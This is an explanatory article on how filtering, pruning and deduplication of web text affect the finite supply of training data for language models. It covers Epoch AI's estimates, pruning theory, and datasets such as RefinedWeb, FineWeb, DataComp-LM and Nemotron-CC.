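# Data filtering and pruning as ways to stretch limited training text

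## How much human text there is, and how filtering changed the estimate

Data filtering and data pruning are ways to choose the text a language model trains on. Developers use them to remove spam, boilerplate and broken pages from web scrapes. Better selection might also make the existing text go further, which matters because the stock of public human writing is finite and training sets have grown quickly.

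A language model reads text as tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word each. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Its loss is its average error at this task. An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. Most open training sets begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots.

The amount of text needed for training grows with compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and their count is the model's size. A fixed compute budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) showed, in experiments on more than 400 models, that size and text should grow in proportion,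 so a model twice as large needs twice the tokens. The best ratio, called compute-optimal, is about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives. Under this rule, a developer with a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text.

Many developers overtrain, which means they choose a smaller model than the compute-optimal rule suggests and train it on far more text, because a small model costs less to run once people are using it. *Common Corpus* (2025) cites an extreme case, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 3,000 times the compute-optimal amount.

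Filtering keeps or drops whole documents based on a rule or a quality score. Pruning ranks training examples by a score, such as how hard they are for a model to predict, and discards some of them based on their rank. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of the same text.

Selection can save compute or stretch the supply of text, and evidence that it does one is not evidence that it does the other. A developer with a pool of 100 trillion unfiltered tokens might have enough compute to train on only 10 trillion. If a filter brings the model to the same loss after 5 trillion, the developer saves half the compute. Discarding text does no harm in this case, because the run would never have reached most of the pool. If the developer instead has enough compute for 200 trillion tokens, it can train for two epochs on the whole pool or four epochs on the better half. The filter stretches the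 supply only if training on the better half produces the better model.

### Epoch AI's estimates

The best-known estimates of the supply come from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast when training sets would catch up with the stock of public human text, and two years later they rewrote the paper using a new method. Epoch's summary of the new version, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), compares the two estimates. In 2022 they put high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up by 2024 (Fortune (2024) reported that date as 2026). In 2024 they put the stock at about 300 trillion "effective" tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. "Effective" means that the figure leaves out text too poor to train on and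 counts the rest more than once, because a model still gains something from text it has already seen.

The new method starts from the size of the web. Villalobos and colleagues took words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew, looked up how many results Google reports for each, and used those counts to estimate the size of Google's index. They got about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 to 1,200 billion. An average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes about four bytes, so the central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which carries the uncertainty in each input through to the result, gives a median of 510 trillion and an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They put Common Crawl alone at 130 trillion, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a compatible figure of more than 100 trillion.

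The authors were 95% confident that developers could train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance, which leaves about 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Drawing on a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, they put the maximum gain from repeating data at 3 to 15 times. They cut the top of that range to 5 because a fifteenfold gain would take an inefficient number of passes over the data. Epoch's summary gives the factor as 2 to 5. Multiplying the low ends of the token range and Epoch's range gives 100 trillion tokens, and multiplying the high ends gives 1,000 trillion. These figures match the published interval, although that interval comes from a simulation.

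The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had historically grown 2.4 times a year. Villalobos and colleagues averaged that trend with a projection based on compute. If compute C is 6 × parameters × tokens and there are 20 tokens per parameter, then the number of tokens is √(20C/6). A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens, and they expect runs of that size to exhaust the stock of text in 2028. Overtraining brings the date forward to 2027 at five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, and to 2025 at a hundred times. Developers could still make progress for a while after the stock runs out by training larger models on a fixed dataset. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would be worth up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

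### Why a filter made the stock larger

Epoch's summary attributes the revision to two findings. The first is that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated corpora, which are collections chosen for quality, such as books and scientific papers. This multiplied the estimated stock by about 5. The second concerns repetition of training text, which multiplied it by a further 2 to 5. Applied to the old estimate of 10 trillion, the two factors give 100 to 250 trillion, which is less than the new estimate of 300 trillion. The gap matters little given an interval that spans a factor of ten, but it suggests treating the factors as a rough account of the change, since the 2024 paper builds its figure from the page count rather than scaling the old number.

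The estimate rose fivefold, even though filters only remove text, because the 2022 version had not counted all the available web text. It modelled high-quality data as a roughly even mix of web text and curated corpora, such as books and papers. The curated text was scarcer, so it limited the total, and web pages beyond the amount needed to match it added nothing. Evidence that web text could be sufficient on its own removed that limit.

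Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) supplied the evidence in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They started from Common Crawl, blocked adult and fraudulent sites, extracted the main text of each page and kept only English. They then used simple rules to remove repetitive and machine-made documents, and strict deduplication to remove near and exact copies. These steps removed nearly 90% of the documents and left about 5 trillion tokens. The team then trained models of identical design on different datasets and averaged each model's accuracy over six tasks. The Pile, in the table below, is a widely used curated collection.

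| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English web text, unfiltered | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| The same web text, filtered | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| Filtered and deduplicated (RefinedWeb) | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Web text did worse than The Pile before cleaning and better afterward. Deduplication contributed more than filtering at both sizes. When Penedo and colleagues applied their pipeline to other datasets, deduplication helped all of them, while the filtering rules slightly lowered accuracy on one. Epoch's summary therefore credits filtering with some gains that came from deduplication.

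None of these runs came close to using up 5 trillion tokens. They compared datasets at an equal number of training tokens, so their results are evidence about how efficiently each dataset uses compute. The results bear on the supply of text only indirectly, because if cleaned web text is as good as books, an estimate of the stock should count it. That inference is reasonable, but it can raise the estimate only once. With the web already counted, a better filter can enlarge the stock only by recovering text from the 60–90% that Epoch treats as unusable. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes one such attempt, a classifier that picks out documents with useful knowledge of obscure subjects from web text of medium or low quality.

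### How firm the usable share is

The result depends heavily on the 10–40% share, and the evidence for that share is thin. Villalobos and colleagues cite two studies. They say that RefinedWeb's filtering stage removed around 30% of the text, but Penedo and colleagues, who built RefinedWeb, report about half. In the other study, *When Less is More* (2023), Marion, Wang and colleagues ranked passages by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is according to a reference model, and trained new models on different slices of the ranking. Keeping the middle half worked best, improving perplexity on held-out text by about 1% over training on everything, and the middle 30% did nearly as well. These models were small, with 124 million parameters, though a 1.5-billion-parameter version showed a similar gain.

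Epoch's paper mistakes a random sample for the result of quality filtering. A footnote says that ordinary filters cut Common Crawl to 20% of its size and pruning then halved it, so the best 10% was enough. Marion and colleagues drew the 20% at random because running so many experiments on the full snapshot was not feasible. If rules keep about half of the text, as in RefinedWeb, and pruning keeps half of that, a quarter remains. This is still within Epoch's range, but the clearest support for the low end was the mistaken 10% figure.

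Duplicates are probably a bigger problem. The usable share applies to deduplicated text, but the 510 trillion tokens come from a count of pages that doesn't subtract passages repeated across pages. In RefinedWeb, deduplication halved the text that remained after filtering. RefinedWeb's yield also allows a rough check. English makes up about 45% of Common Crawl's pages, or some 58 trillion of its 130 trillion tokens, and RefinedWeb kept 5 trillion of those, between 8% and 9%. The same yield across the whole indexed web would be about 44 trillion tokens, and repeating that text in training would raise the figure to somewhere between 90 and 220 trillion. This estimate is on the low side because RefinedWeb used strict settings and deliberately left out sources such as Wikipedia, but it still points to the lower part of Epoch's interval.

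Epoch does not expect data selection to produce another increase as large as the one in its own estimate. It calls the gains from pruning and similar techniques modest, noting that pruning in Marion's experiments helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and that another selection method was worth about as much as 20% more data. It thinks the benefit probably cannot exceed that of removing the text that actively makes a model worse.

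### How close recent training sets come

Several leading developers don't disclose the size of their training sets, so any comparison rests on those that do. Several models from 2024 and 2025 trained on roughly 15 to 18 trillion tokens. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) lists 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek V3, about 15 trillion for Llama 3.3 and up to 18 trillion for Qwen 2.5, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion. Qwen 3 had already used about twice as many in 2025, 36 trillion, and the larger sets disclosed in 2026 come close to that. GLM-5 trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, Microsoft (2026) gives 30 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1, all from human-generated data, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 32 and 33 trillion for its two models. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives a larger figure, 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, but that includes images and video. If training sets had grown from 10 trillion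 tokens in 2024 at Epoch's historical rate, they would have reached nearly 60 trillion by now.

Such totals are only loosely comparable. Some include a lot of synthetic text, written by other models. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens in a set of about 19.7 trillion, VentureBeat reports over 8 trillion for Arcee's Trinity Large, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) puts its synthetic pretraining text at about 10 trillion. Token counts also depend on how the software splits up words. The 12.5 trillion tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) would come to more than 15 trillion under other recent methods of splitting.

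DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens equal between a sixth and two thirds of the 50 to 200 trillion tokens of usable text that exist before any repetition. They equal only about a ninth of the 300 trillion estimate, but that figure includes the gain from repetition. Common Crawl alone, at the same usable share, would yield 13 to 52 trillion. The largest disclosed datasets are therefore about as big as all the text worth keeping in the main open archive, and a developer who wants to go much further has to find text elsewhere, repeat it, generate it or relax the filter.

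Web text is also getting harder to access. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) notes that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023. *Common Corpus* cites a finding that 5% of the tokens in C4, an older web dataset, became restricted within one year, and that a disproportionate number of them came from the best-maintained sources.

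## The theory of pruning: when fewer examples teach as much

A model's error usually falls as a power law in the number of training examples P, in proportion to 1/P^ν for some fixed exponent ν. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, cite an exponent of 0.095 for a large language model, which means that ten times the data lowers the loss by only about 20%. They took this slow progress as a sign that many examples repeat what the model has already learned, so a developer who could pick out the rest would need far less data. They calculated how much less in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, then tested the predictions on image classifiers.

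### A teacher, a probe and a student

The theory concerns perceptrons, a simple kind of classifier. A perceptron multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the total. The weights define a flat boundary, and the output depends on which side of it an input lies.

1. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels P random inputs. The ratio α = P/N is the number of examples per parameter.
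2. A "probe" perceptron trains briefly on these examples, which leaves its weights at some angle θ to the teacher's.
3. Each example gets a margin, its distance from the probe's boundary, with a minus sign if the probe has the label wrong. A small margin marks a hard example.
4. The experimenter keeps a fraction f of the examples, normally the hardest.
5. A new "student" perceptron trains to completion on what remains, and the experimenter measures its error on fresh inputs.

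Suppose first that the probe matches the teacher exactly. Without pruning, the student's error is proportional to 1/α, so halving it takes twice the examples. If the experimenter always keeps the same fraction f of the examples, choosing the hardest, the error at first falls exponentially with the number kept, then returns to the 1/α law. The exponential fall continues only if f shrinks as the starting pool grows. Most random inputs lie far from the boundary, where a half-trained student already gives the right answer, so each new one adds less information than the last. With the best choice of f, the information gained from each kept example approaches a fixed amount instead of zero.

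Keeping hard examples is the right choice only when data is plentiful. A student model with few examples per parameter learns less from the hardest examples than from a random sample, because it cannot locate the decision boundary even roughly from borderline cases. It learns more from easy examples.

Errors in the probe limit the gains from pruning. The examples a probe scores as hardest lie along its own boundary, which may be some way from the teacher's. A probe that is 10° off mislabels about one input in 18, and keeping less than 24% of a large pool then brings no further gain. At 20°, the limit is 46%. Pruning beyond these limits turns the exponential law back into a power law, so the full exponential gain requires a nearly perfect score.

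### Tests on images

Sorscher and colleagues trained standard image networks on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes). On all three, when they pruned larger pools more heavily, error fell faster than a power law in the number of images kept. On CIFAR-10, the best examples to keep also switched from easy to hard as the pool grew, as predicted. On SVHN, error returned to a power law when they pruned using scores from a probe trained for 4 epochs, but not when the probe was trained for 40.

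They then compared ten scores on ImageNet, eight from earlier work and two of their own. Most beat random selection, but only a few let a model trained on noticeably fewer images match one trained on the full dataset. The best of the earlier scores, memorization, measures how much a model's chance of labelling an image correctly rises when that image is in its training set. Computing it takes a great deal of processing. One of the new scores needs no labels. It uses a trained network's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images, with similar images getting similar lists. An algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters, and an image far from its nearest cluster centre counts as hard. This score takes much less computation than memorization and did as well until only 70–80% of the images remained.

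When the best scores were used to prune examples, training on 80% of ImageNet gave roughly the same accuracy as training on all of it. This saves a fifth of the training but doesn't give a better model to a developer who already has the whole dataset. Training on the pruned set for as many steps as the full set, and so for more epochs, often raised accuracy, though this gain levelled off early.

### What pruning does for a fixed pool

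The exponential law depends on the number of examples the student trains on, not the size of the pool they came from. Dohmatob (2026) shows in *Hard Way, The Only Way* that with a linear student, random inputs and a teacher that makes no mistakes, the best achievable error from a pool of P examples is proportional to N/P. Halving the error therefore takes about twice the pool, however good the selection. Pruning lets the training set grow slowly as the pool repeatedly doubles, but someone still has to collect the discarded examples. Sorscher's student already improves at the N/P rate without pruning, so on a fixed pool pruning could at most lower its error by a constant factor.

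Dohmatob does find a case where pruning a fixed pool greatly reduces error. The student minimises squared error, which penalises even correct answers if their margin is too wide, and its error on the full pool falls only as √(N/P). Training on roughly the 2N hardest examples restores the N/P rate. With 100 examples per parameter, Dohmatob's formulas give an error of 2.4% on the full pool and 0.23% on the hardest 2%. But pruning here compensates for a poor training objective, since Sorscher's student reaches the N/P rate on unpruned data. The proof also assumes a selector whose boundary matches the true one, and a developer with such a selector would already have a perfect classifier.

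A text shortage looks more like the opposite case, because the number of examples per parameter falls when models grow and the stock of text does not. For pools much smaller than the number of parameters, Dohmatob proves that a perfect selector should keep the easiest 54%. According to the formulas, this selection is worth about 27% more examples, a modest gain. The gain shrinks as the selector gets worse and disappears at 30° from the truth, where the selector is wrong on one example in six. From that angle on, the student does best training on all the examples.

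In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) extended the theory to cover the mistakes that real labels contain. They compared keeping hard examples with keeping a random sample in four situations, with data either scarce or abundant and labels either accurate or poor. A small set of hard examples beat the full pool only when data was abundant and labels were accurate. In the other three situations, the error was lowest when the student trained on everything. They did not test easy examples in this comparison, so it does not contradict the 54% result. On ImageNet, they used one model both to label the images and to select among them. Keeping the easy examples worked better when that model had learned from 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million.

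Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain a well-known result in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 selected reasoning problems scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition, against 53.3% for one fine-tuned on the whole pool of 59,000. On the competition's hardest questions, however, a million examples worked much better than a thousand. We can learn little from such experiments about the supply of pretraining text, because the model has been trained on trillions of tokens before the selection begins.

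Pruning has a clearer advantage when some of the data does harm. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, found cases in which training on a selected subset beat training on the full sample, though some popular selection methods did much worse than the best possible method. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) gives a simple example with noisy labels. A classifier trained on all the data gets some of those examples wrong, and a second classifier trained without them is more accurate. Spam and garbled pages probably do similar harm in web text, and removing them can improve the final model even when text is scarce.

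### Why heavy pruning often fails

In practice, random selection beats most scoring methods once a developer keeps 30% of the data or less. In *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, Ayed and Hayou (2023) explain why this can happen with any method that scores examples one by one and keeps those on one side of a cutoff. Such a method changes the distribution of the data. As the pool grows, the trained model approaches the best model for the kept examples, which may not be the best model for the original data. This gap can remain even with unlimited data, whereas with random selection it shrinks to zero. Ayed and Hayou suggest using perhaps 10% of the budget for randomly chosen examples to correct the shift, but they do not claim that this reliably beats random selection.

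Pruning doesn't change the best weights for Sorscher's perceptrons, because the teacher labels every example correctly. But a language model learns how likely each word is to come next, which depends on the mix of text, so heavy pruning changes the probabilities it is trained to predict.

### Pruning text

The first attempts to apply these ideas to text targeted redundancy. In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) looked for "semantic duplicates", which ordinary deduplication misses, such as pages built from one template with only a place name changed. They computed an embedding for every document, clustered the embeddings and compared all pairs within each cluster. Where documents were more similar than a chosen threshold, they kept one and dropped the rest.

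The method worked best on LAION, a collection of captioned images with so many duplicates that one cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. Removing half of a 440-million-image version lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than half a percentage point. When a model trained on the remaining half for three quarters of the usual number of steps, its accuracy reached 69.2%, compared with 68.7% for the full set. The full-set model had already made 32 passes over its data, so this is some evidence that removing duplicates can produce a better model from a fixed pool of data.

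On C4, which is cleaner, one pass over the pruned text produced a worse model than one pass over the full text. When Abbas and colleagues repeated the pruned text, their models matched the one-pass, full-text baseline with up to about 15% less compute, or 5% less when they kept 80% of the text.

In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) combined this method with Sorscher's clustering score. They removed semantic duplicates, clustered the remaining documents again and discarded those closest to the cluster centres. When they selected from a pool four times the size of the training set, a 6.7-billion-parameter model matched the baseline with 20% fewer training steps. As Ayed and Hayou's argument would suggest, the effect was uneven. The models became better at predicting instructions and answers but worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

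Tirumala and colleagues also tested a shortage, with a budget of 40 billion training tokens. The table gives perplexity, for which lower is better.

| Training text (1.3 billion parameters) | Non-web text and curated web text | Instructions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion random tokens, read once | 16.27 | 14.19 |
| 20 billion random tokens, read twice | 16.39 | 14.37 |
| 20 billion selected tokens, read twice | 16.10 | 13.85 |

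Training twice on selected text beat training once on new text by 1% to 2%. The paper is not entirely clear about the size of the pool from which the text was selected. The body text sets it equal to the 40-billion-token training budget, but a figure describes keeping a quarter of the documents. If the 20 billion selected tokens were that quarter, the pool held 80 billion tokens, and the selector had twice as much text to draw on as the one-pass baseline.

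Marion and colleagues got their 1% gain from the middle half of their perplexity ranking under conditions closer to a real shortage. Their pool held 7.6 billion tokens and each small model trained on 33 billion, so the baseline went through the whole pool about 4.4 times and the better model went through its half nearly nine times. Text with the lowest perplexity, the easiest to predict, made the worst training set. That fits the theory, since these models had about 60 tokens per parameter, but the theory does not explain why the middle of the ranking beat the hardest text. One likely reason is that very high perplexity often marks garbled text, which the teacher in Sorscher's theory never produces. Two scores that take more compute, including a version of memorization, did no better than random selection.

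Two details make the 1% gain harder to interpret. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, which trained for the equivalent of a single pass, some models trained on randomly pruned text also beat the model trained on everything, so good selection can't explain all of the improvement there. And the best ranking came from a 52-billion-parameter model that had trained on a far larger web dataset, so the selection relied on a great deal of text from outside the pool. Rankings from a 124-million-parameter model gave results about 2% worse, enough to eliminate the gain.

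## Experiments at a fixed training budget: FineWeb and DataComp-LM

The best-known evidence for filtering text comes from two projects released in 2024, FineWeb and DataComp-LM. Like the RefinedWeb team, both compare differently filtered datasets by training identical models on the same number of tokens from each and testing them. A higher score means the filter selects text that is more useful per token. But most of these runs again use only a small part of the available text, so they provide little evidence about whether a filter leaves enough for a long training run.

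### FineWeb

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes an English dataset drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. To test each processing step, the team at the AI company Hugging Face trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on each version of the data and averaged their scores over eight benchmarks. Filter tests used about 28 billion tokens, while some deduplication tests and the final comparisons used 350 billion.

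Basic filters like RefinedWeb's left 36 trillion tokens. Deduplication within each snapshot reduced this to 20 trillion, and further rules brought it to 15 trillion. The team compared how much each rule helped with how much text it removed. One rule from the older C4 dataset, which deletes lines that don't end in punctuation, helped more than any other C4 rule but removed about 30% of the tokens. The team replaced it with a milder rule that removed about 10%, dropping a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. Together with two other new rules, this removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

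The team had first tried to deduplicate all 96 snapshots together. It worked backward from the newest and removed every page that closely matched one it had already processed. This removed up to 90% of the data in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens overall. A model trained on a sample of those tokens scored little better than one trained on text with no deduplication, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

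To find out why, the researchers trained one model on the 31 billion tokens of a 2013 snapshot that had survived deduplication, and another on 171 billion tokens of the text that deduplication had removed. The model trained on the removed text was better. The surviving text contained more advertising, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the team's longer online account, suggests that a page with no match in any other snapshot is often of poor quality. Good pages probably stay online longer, so the crawler collects them repeatedly, and keeping only one copy of each page raises the share of junk.

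The failed version kept one copy of each page, which cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, so the 15 trillion in the final dataset must include many copies of the same pages. Short tests hardly reveal this duplication. Hugging Face simulated a 20-trillion-token dataset in which every document appears 100 times. A sample of 1 billion tokens contained almost no repeats, but in a sample of 1 trillion most documents appeared several times.

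### FineWeb-Edu

The team then built a stricter dataset, FineWeb-Edu, with a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents. The team first used Llama 3 70B, a much larger language model from Meta, to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that highly technical pages would not get the best ratings. The classifier learned to predict these ratings and scored all of FineWeb. Pages with a score of 3 or more made up 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the dataset. A threshold of 2 left 5.4 trillion, or 36%.

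After 350 billion training tokens, the model trained on the strict version of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, against 33% for the model trained on FineWeb. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing would give 25%. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on the next-best open dataset took about 300 billion, so a developer who cares about MMLU needs much less compute with FineWeb-Edu.

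Some of the gain probably comes from how closely the filter matches the tests, since ARC covers the same school-level knowledge that high ratings went to. The filter also reduced the share of text about business, entertainment and travel. The FineWeb-Edu model was better than the FineWeb model at predicting text from Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse on broad web text and social media.

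### DataComp-LM

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned the same design into a public contest. Its pool holds 240 trillion unfiltered tokens extracted from all the Common Crawl data collected before 2023. Entrants choose one of five scales, with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and receive a random part of the pool. They select text from it, train a model with a fixed recipe and test the model on 53 tasks. The main score, CORE, averages results on 22 of these tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

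The organisers first reproduced RefinedWeb's cleaning steps, then compared ways to select from the cleaned text. The table shows scores for models with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Selection method | CORE |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb's steps alone | 27.5 |
| Pages with the most important incoming links | 26.1 |
| SemDeDup (removing duplicates in meaning) | 27.1 |
| Classifier using document embeddings | 27.2 |
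| Asking a language model whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| Confidence of a small language model in the text | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The winner, fastText, is a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of words. It was trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half ordinary pages from RefinedWeb. The good examples were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The choice of good examples had a large effect. Models with 6.9 billion parameters scored 41.0 on CORE with these examples, compared with 35.7 when Wikipedia was used instead.

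Stricter filtering also helped. Keeping the top 10% of documents gave a score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. But on the average over all 53 tasks, 15% did as well as 10%. The organisers chose 10%, which left 3.8 trillion tokens. This was only 1.6% of the original 240 trillion because cleaning and deduplication had already removed most of the pool.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this set, with some code and mathematics added. It scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% after training on 15 trillion tokens, with 6.6 times as much compute. Filtering probably explains only part of the difference in compute, because Llama 3 8B was heavily overtrained. It saw nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and each extra token adds little by then.

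A more informative comparison holds the training recipe constant. After about 280 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DataComp-LM's set scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 37.3% for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the high score. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU, the score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

### Why the contest favours strict filters

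At the smallest of DataComp-LM's five scales, entrants filter a pool of 469 billion tokens for a training run of 8.2 billion. At the largest, they filter 15.7 trillion tokens for a run of 276 billion. The pool is about 57 times the size of the training run at all five scales. A filter can therefore discard 98% of the pool and still leave enough text to train without repeating any, so the benchmark doesn't reward a looser filter for keeping more text.

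The winning filter couldn't be much stricter without forcing the model to repeat text, which would start to lower the filter's score in the contest. If it keeps 1.6% of every pool, as it does of the whole, training makes about nine tenths of a pass over the remaining text. The organisers found that results for small models predicted results for large ones well, with correlations of about 0.9. But every scale has the same ratio of pool to training tokens, so this agreement doesn't show that the ranking of filters would hold when text is scarce.

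Large developers have much less room to discard text than entrants in the DataComp-LM contest, who are far from a shortage. DeepSeek's 2026 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the 240-trillion-token pool. To train on that many tokens from DataComp-LM's filtered set alone, a developer would have to go through its 3.8 trillion tokens almost nine times. In practice, developers also use other languages, code, books and their own web crawls.

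The supply of distinct text is smaller still, because the set contains many duplicates. Li and colleagues report that about 2 trillion tokens remain after removing exact copies across the whole set, and about 1 trillion after removing near-copies. So their 7-billion-parameter model had already trained on its distinct text more than twice on average. They name the strict filter as a possible limitation and call for research on how strict filtering interacts with repetition. In later experiments with small samples of the same pool, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that unfiltered text eventually gave better results than any of the five filters tested, once larger models had trained on it enough times.

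### What a quality classifier selects

A classifier like DataComp-LM's learns to tell a small reference set of good documents from ordinary web pages. Many developers assume that the pages it scores highest are the ones most like the reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that the score measures something else. Let p(good) be how common a type of document is in the reference set, and p(web) how common it is on the web. An ideal classifier gives that type the score

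p(good) / (p(good) + p(web)).

The ranking therefore depends only on the ratio of how common a kind of document is in the reference set to how common it is on the web. Suppose recipes make up 5% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while chemistry explanations make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. Recipes are more common in the reference set, but their ratio is 1 and chemistry's is 10, so the classifier ranks chemistry higher. A document can score well because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the web.

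The researchers tested the consequences by training 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered using several reference sets. Stricter filters generally raised accuracy on ARC's easier questions. But with most reference sets, filtering beyond a certain point made the models worse at predicting the reference set. With two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted it less well than models trained with no filter. The models got better at predicting the part of the reference set least like ordinary web text and worse at predicting the rest.

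Removing noise can't fully explain the rise in test scores. In one experiment, the team used the best 20% of a web dataset as a new reference set, filtered the web again and kept the top 1%. A model trained on that 1% scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for one trained directly on the new reference set. Most garbled pages should already be missing from the best 20%, and the paper attributes the remaining gain to the kind of text selected, which is closer to the benchmark questions.

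Another experiment supports this reading. When the researchers made text worse by shuffling the words in some documents, models trained on cleaner versions usually predicted even the messier ones better. But models trained on pages the classifier scored highly had no general advantage on low-scoring pages. Many low-scoring pages therefore seem to differ from the tests in subject or style, without being bad text. If so, a strict cutoff may throw away a lot of text that could still teach a model something. These experiments can't measure how much is lost, because Nait Saada and colleagues always kept enough text to avoid repetition.

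### Datasets that keep more text

In *Nemotron-CC*, an NVIDIA project, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such text. They ran the classifiers from FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM on the same snapshot and pooled the documents that either one rated as high quality. The two classifiers agreed on only 10% of the pooled documents, so each of these successful filters must be discarding much text that the other rates as high quality.

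The team combined three classifiers and gave each document the highest of its three ranks. In a test on 13 snapshots, the combination labelled 25% of the text high quality, compared with 11% for DataComp-LM's classifier and 8% for FineWeb-Edu's. Models trained on the larger selection scored about as well or slightly better. Two changes to earlier steps, a different program for extracting text from web pages and an exemption from the usual cleaning rules, together increased the amount of high-quality text by 57%.

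The finished Nemotron-CC dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens. Of these, 4.4 trillion are real text with near-copies removed, more than four times as much as in DataComp-LM's set. The other 1.9 trillion are synthetic, mostly rewritten versions of web pages. In training runs of 1 trillion tokens, with 73% from the dataset under test, models averaged 57.8% over ten benchmarks with Nemotron-CC and 57.0% with DataComp-LM's set. Synthetic text probably accounts for some of Nemotron-CC's score. It added 0.9 to 1.5 points in separate tests, so the real text alone might do slightly worse than DataComp-LM's.

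Su and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, which trained on the same number of tokens. Averaged over all ten tests, the lead was only half a point. They did not train a model on DataComp-LM's set for as many tokens, so the run doesn't isolate the benefit of having more distinct text.

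The table compares the main open web datasets. The counts of distinct text for FineWeb-Edu, DataComp-LM and Nemotron-CC are estimates by Su and colleagues.

| Dataset | Total tokens | Distinct real tokens | What the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (2024) | 15 trillion | about 4 trillion at most | Pages that pass the rules |
| FineWeb-Edu, loose (2024) | 5.4 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 36% of FineWeb |
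| FineWeb-Edu, strict (2024) | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 9% of FineWeb |
| DataComp-LM's set (2024) | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | Top 10% after cleaning |
| Nemotron-CC (2025) | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | All quality levels, labelled |
| Dolma 3, web pool (2025) | 8.1 trillion | 8.1 trillion at most | Pages that pass the rules, ranked |
| CuraWeb (2026) | 2 trillion | not reported | Weighted sample of 6.4 billion pages |

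RefinedWeb has 5 trillion tokens, FineWeb has 4 trillion after full deduplication, and Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion. These totals are similar even though the three teams used different methods, which suggests that Common Crawl holds roughly 4 to 5 trillion tokens of distinct, reasonably clean English. The strict filters keep a quarter of this or less.

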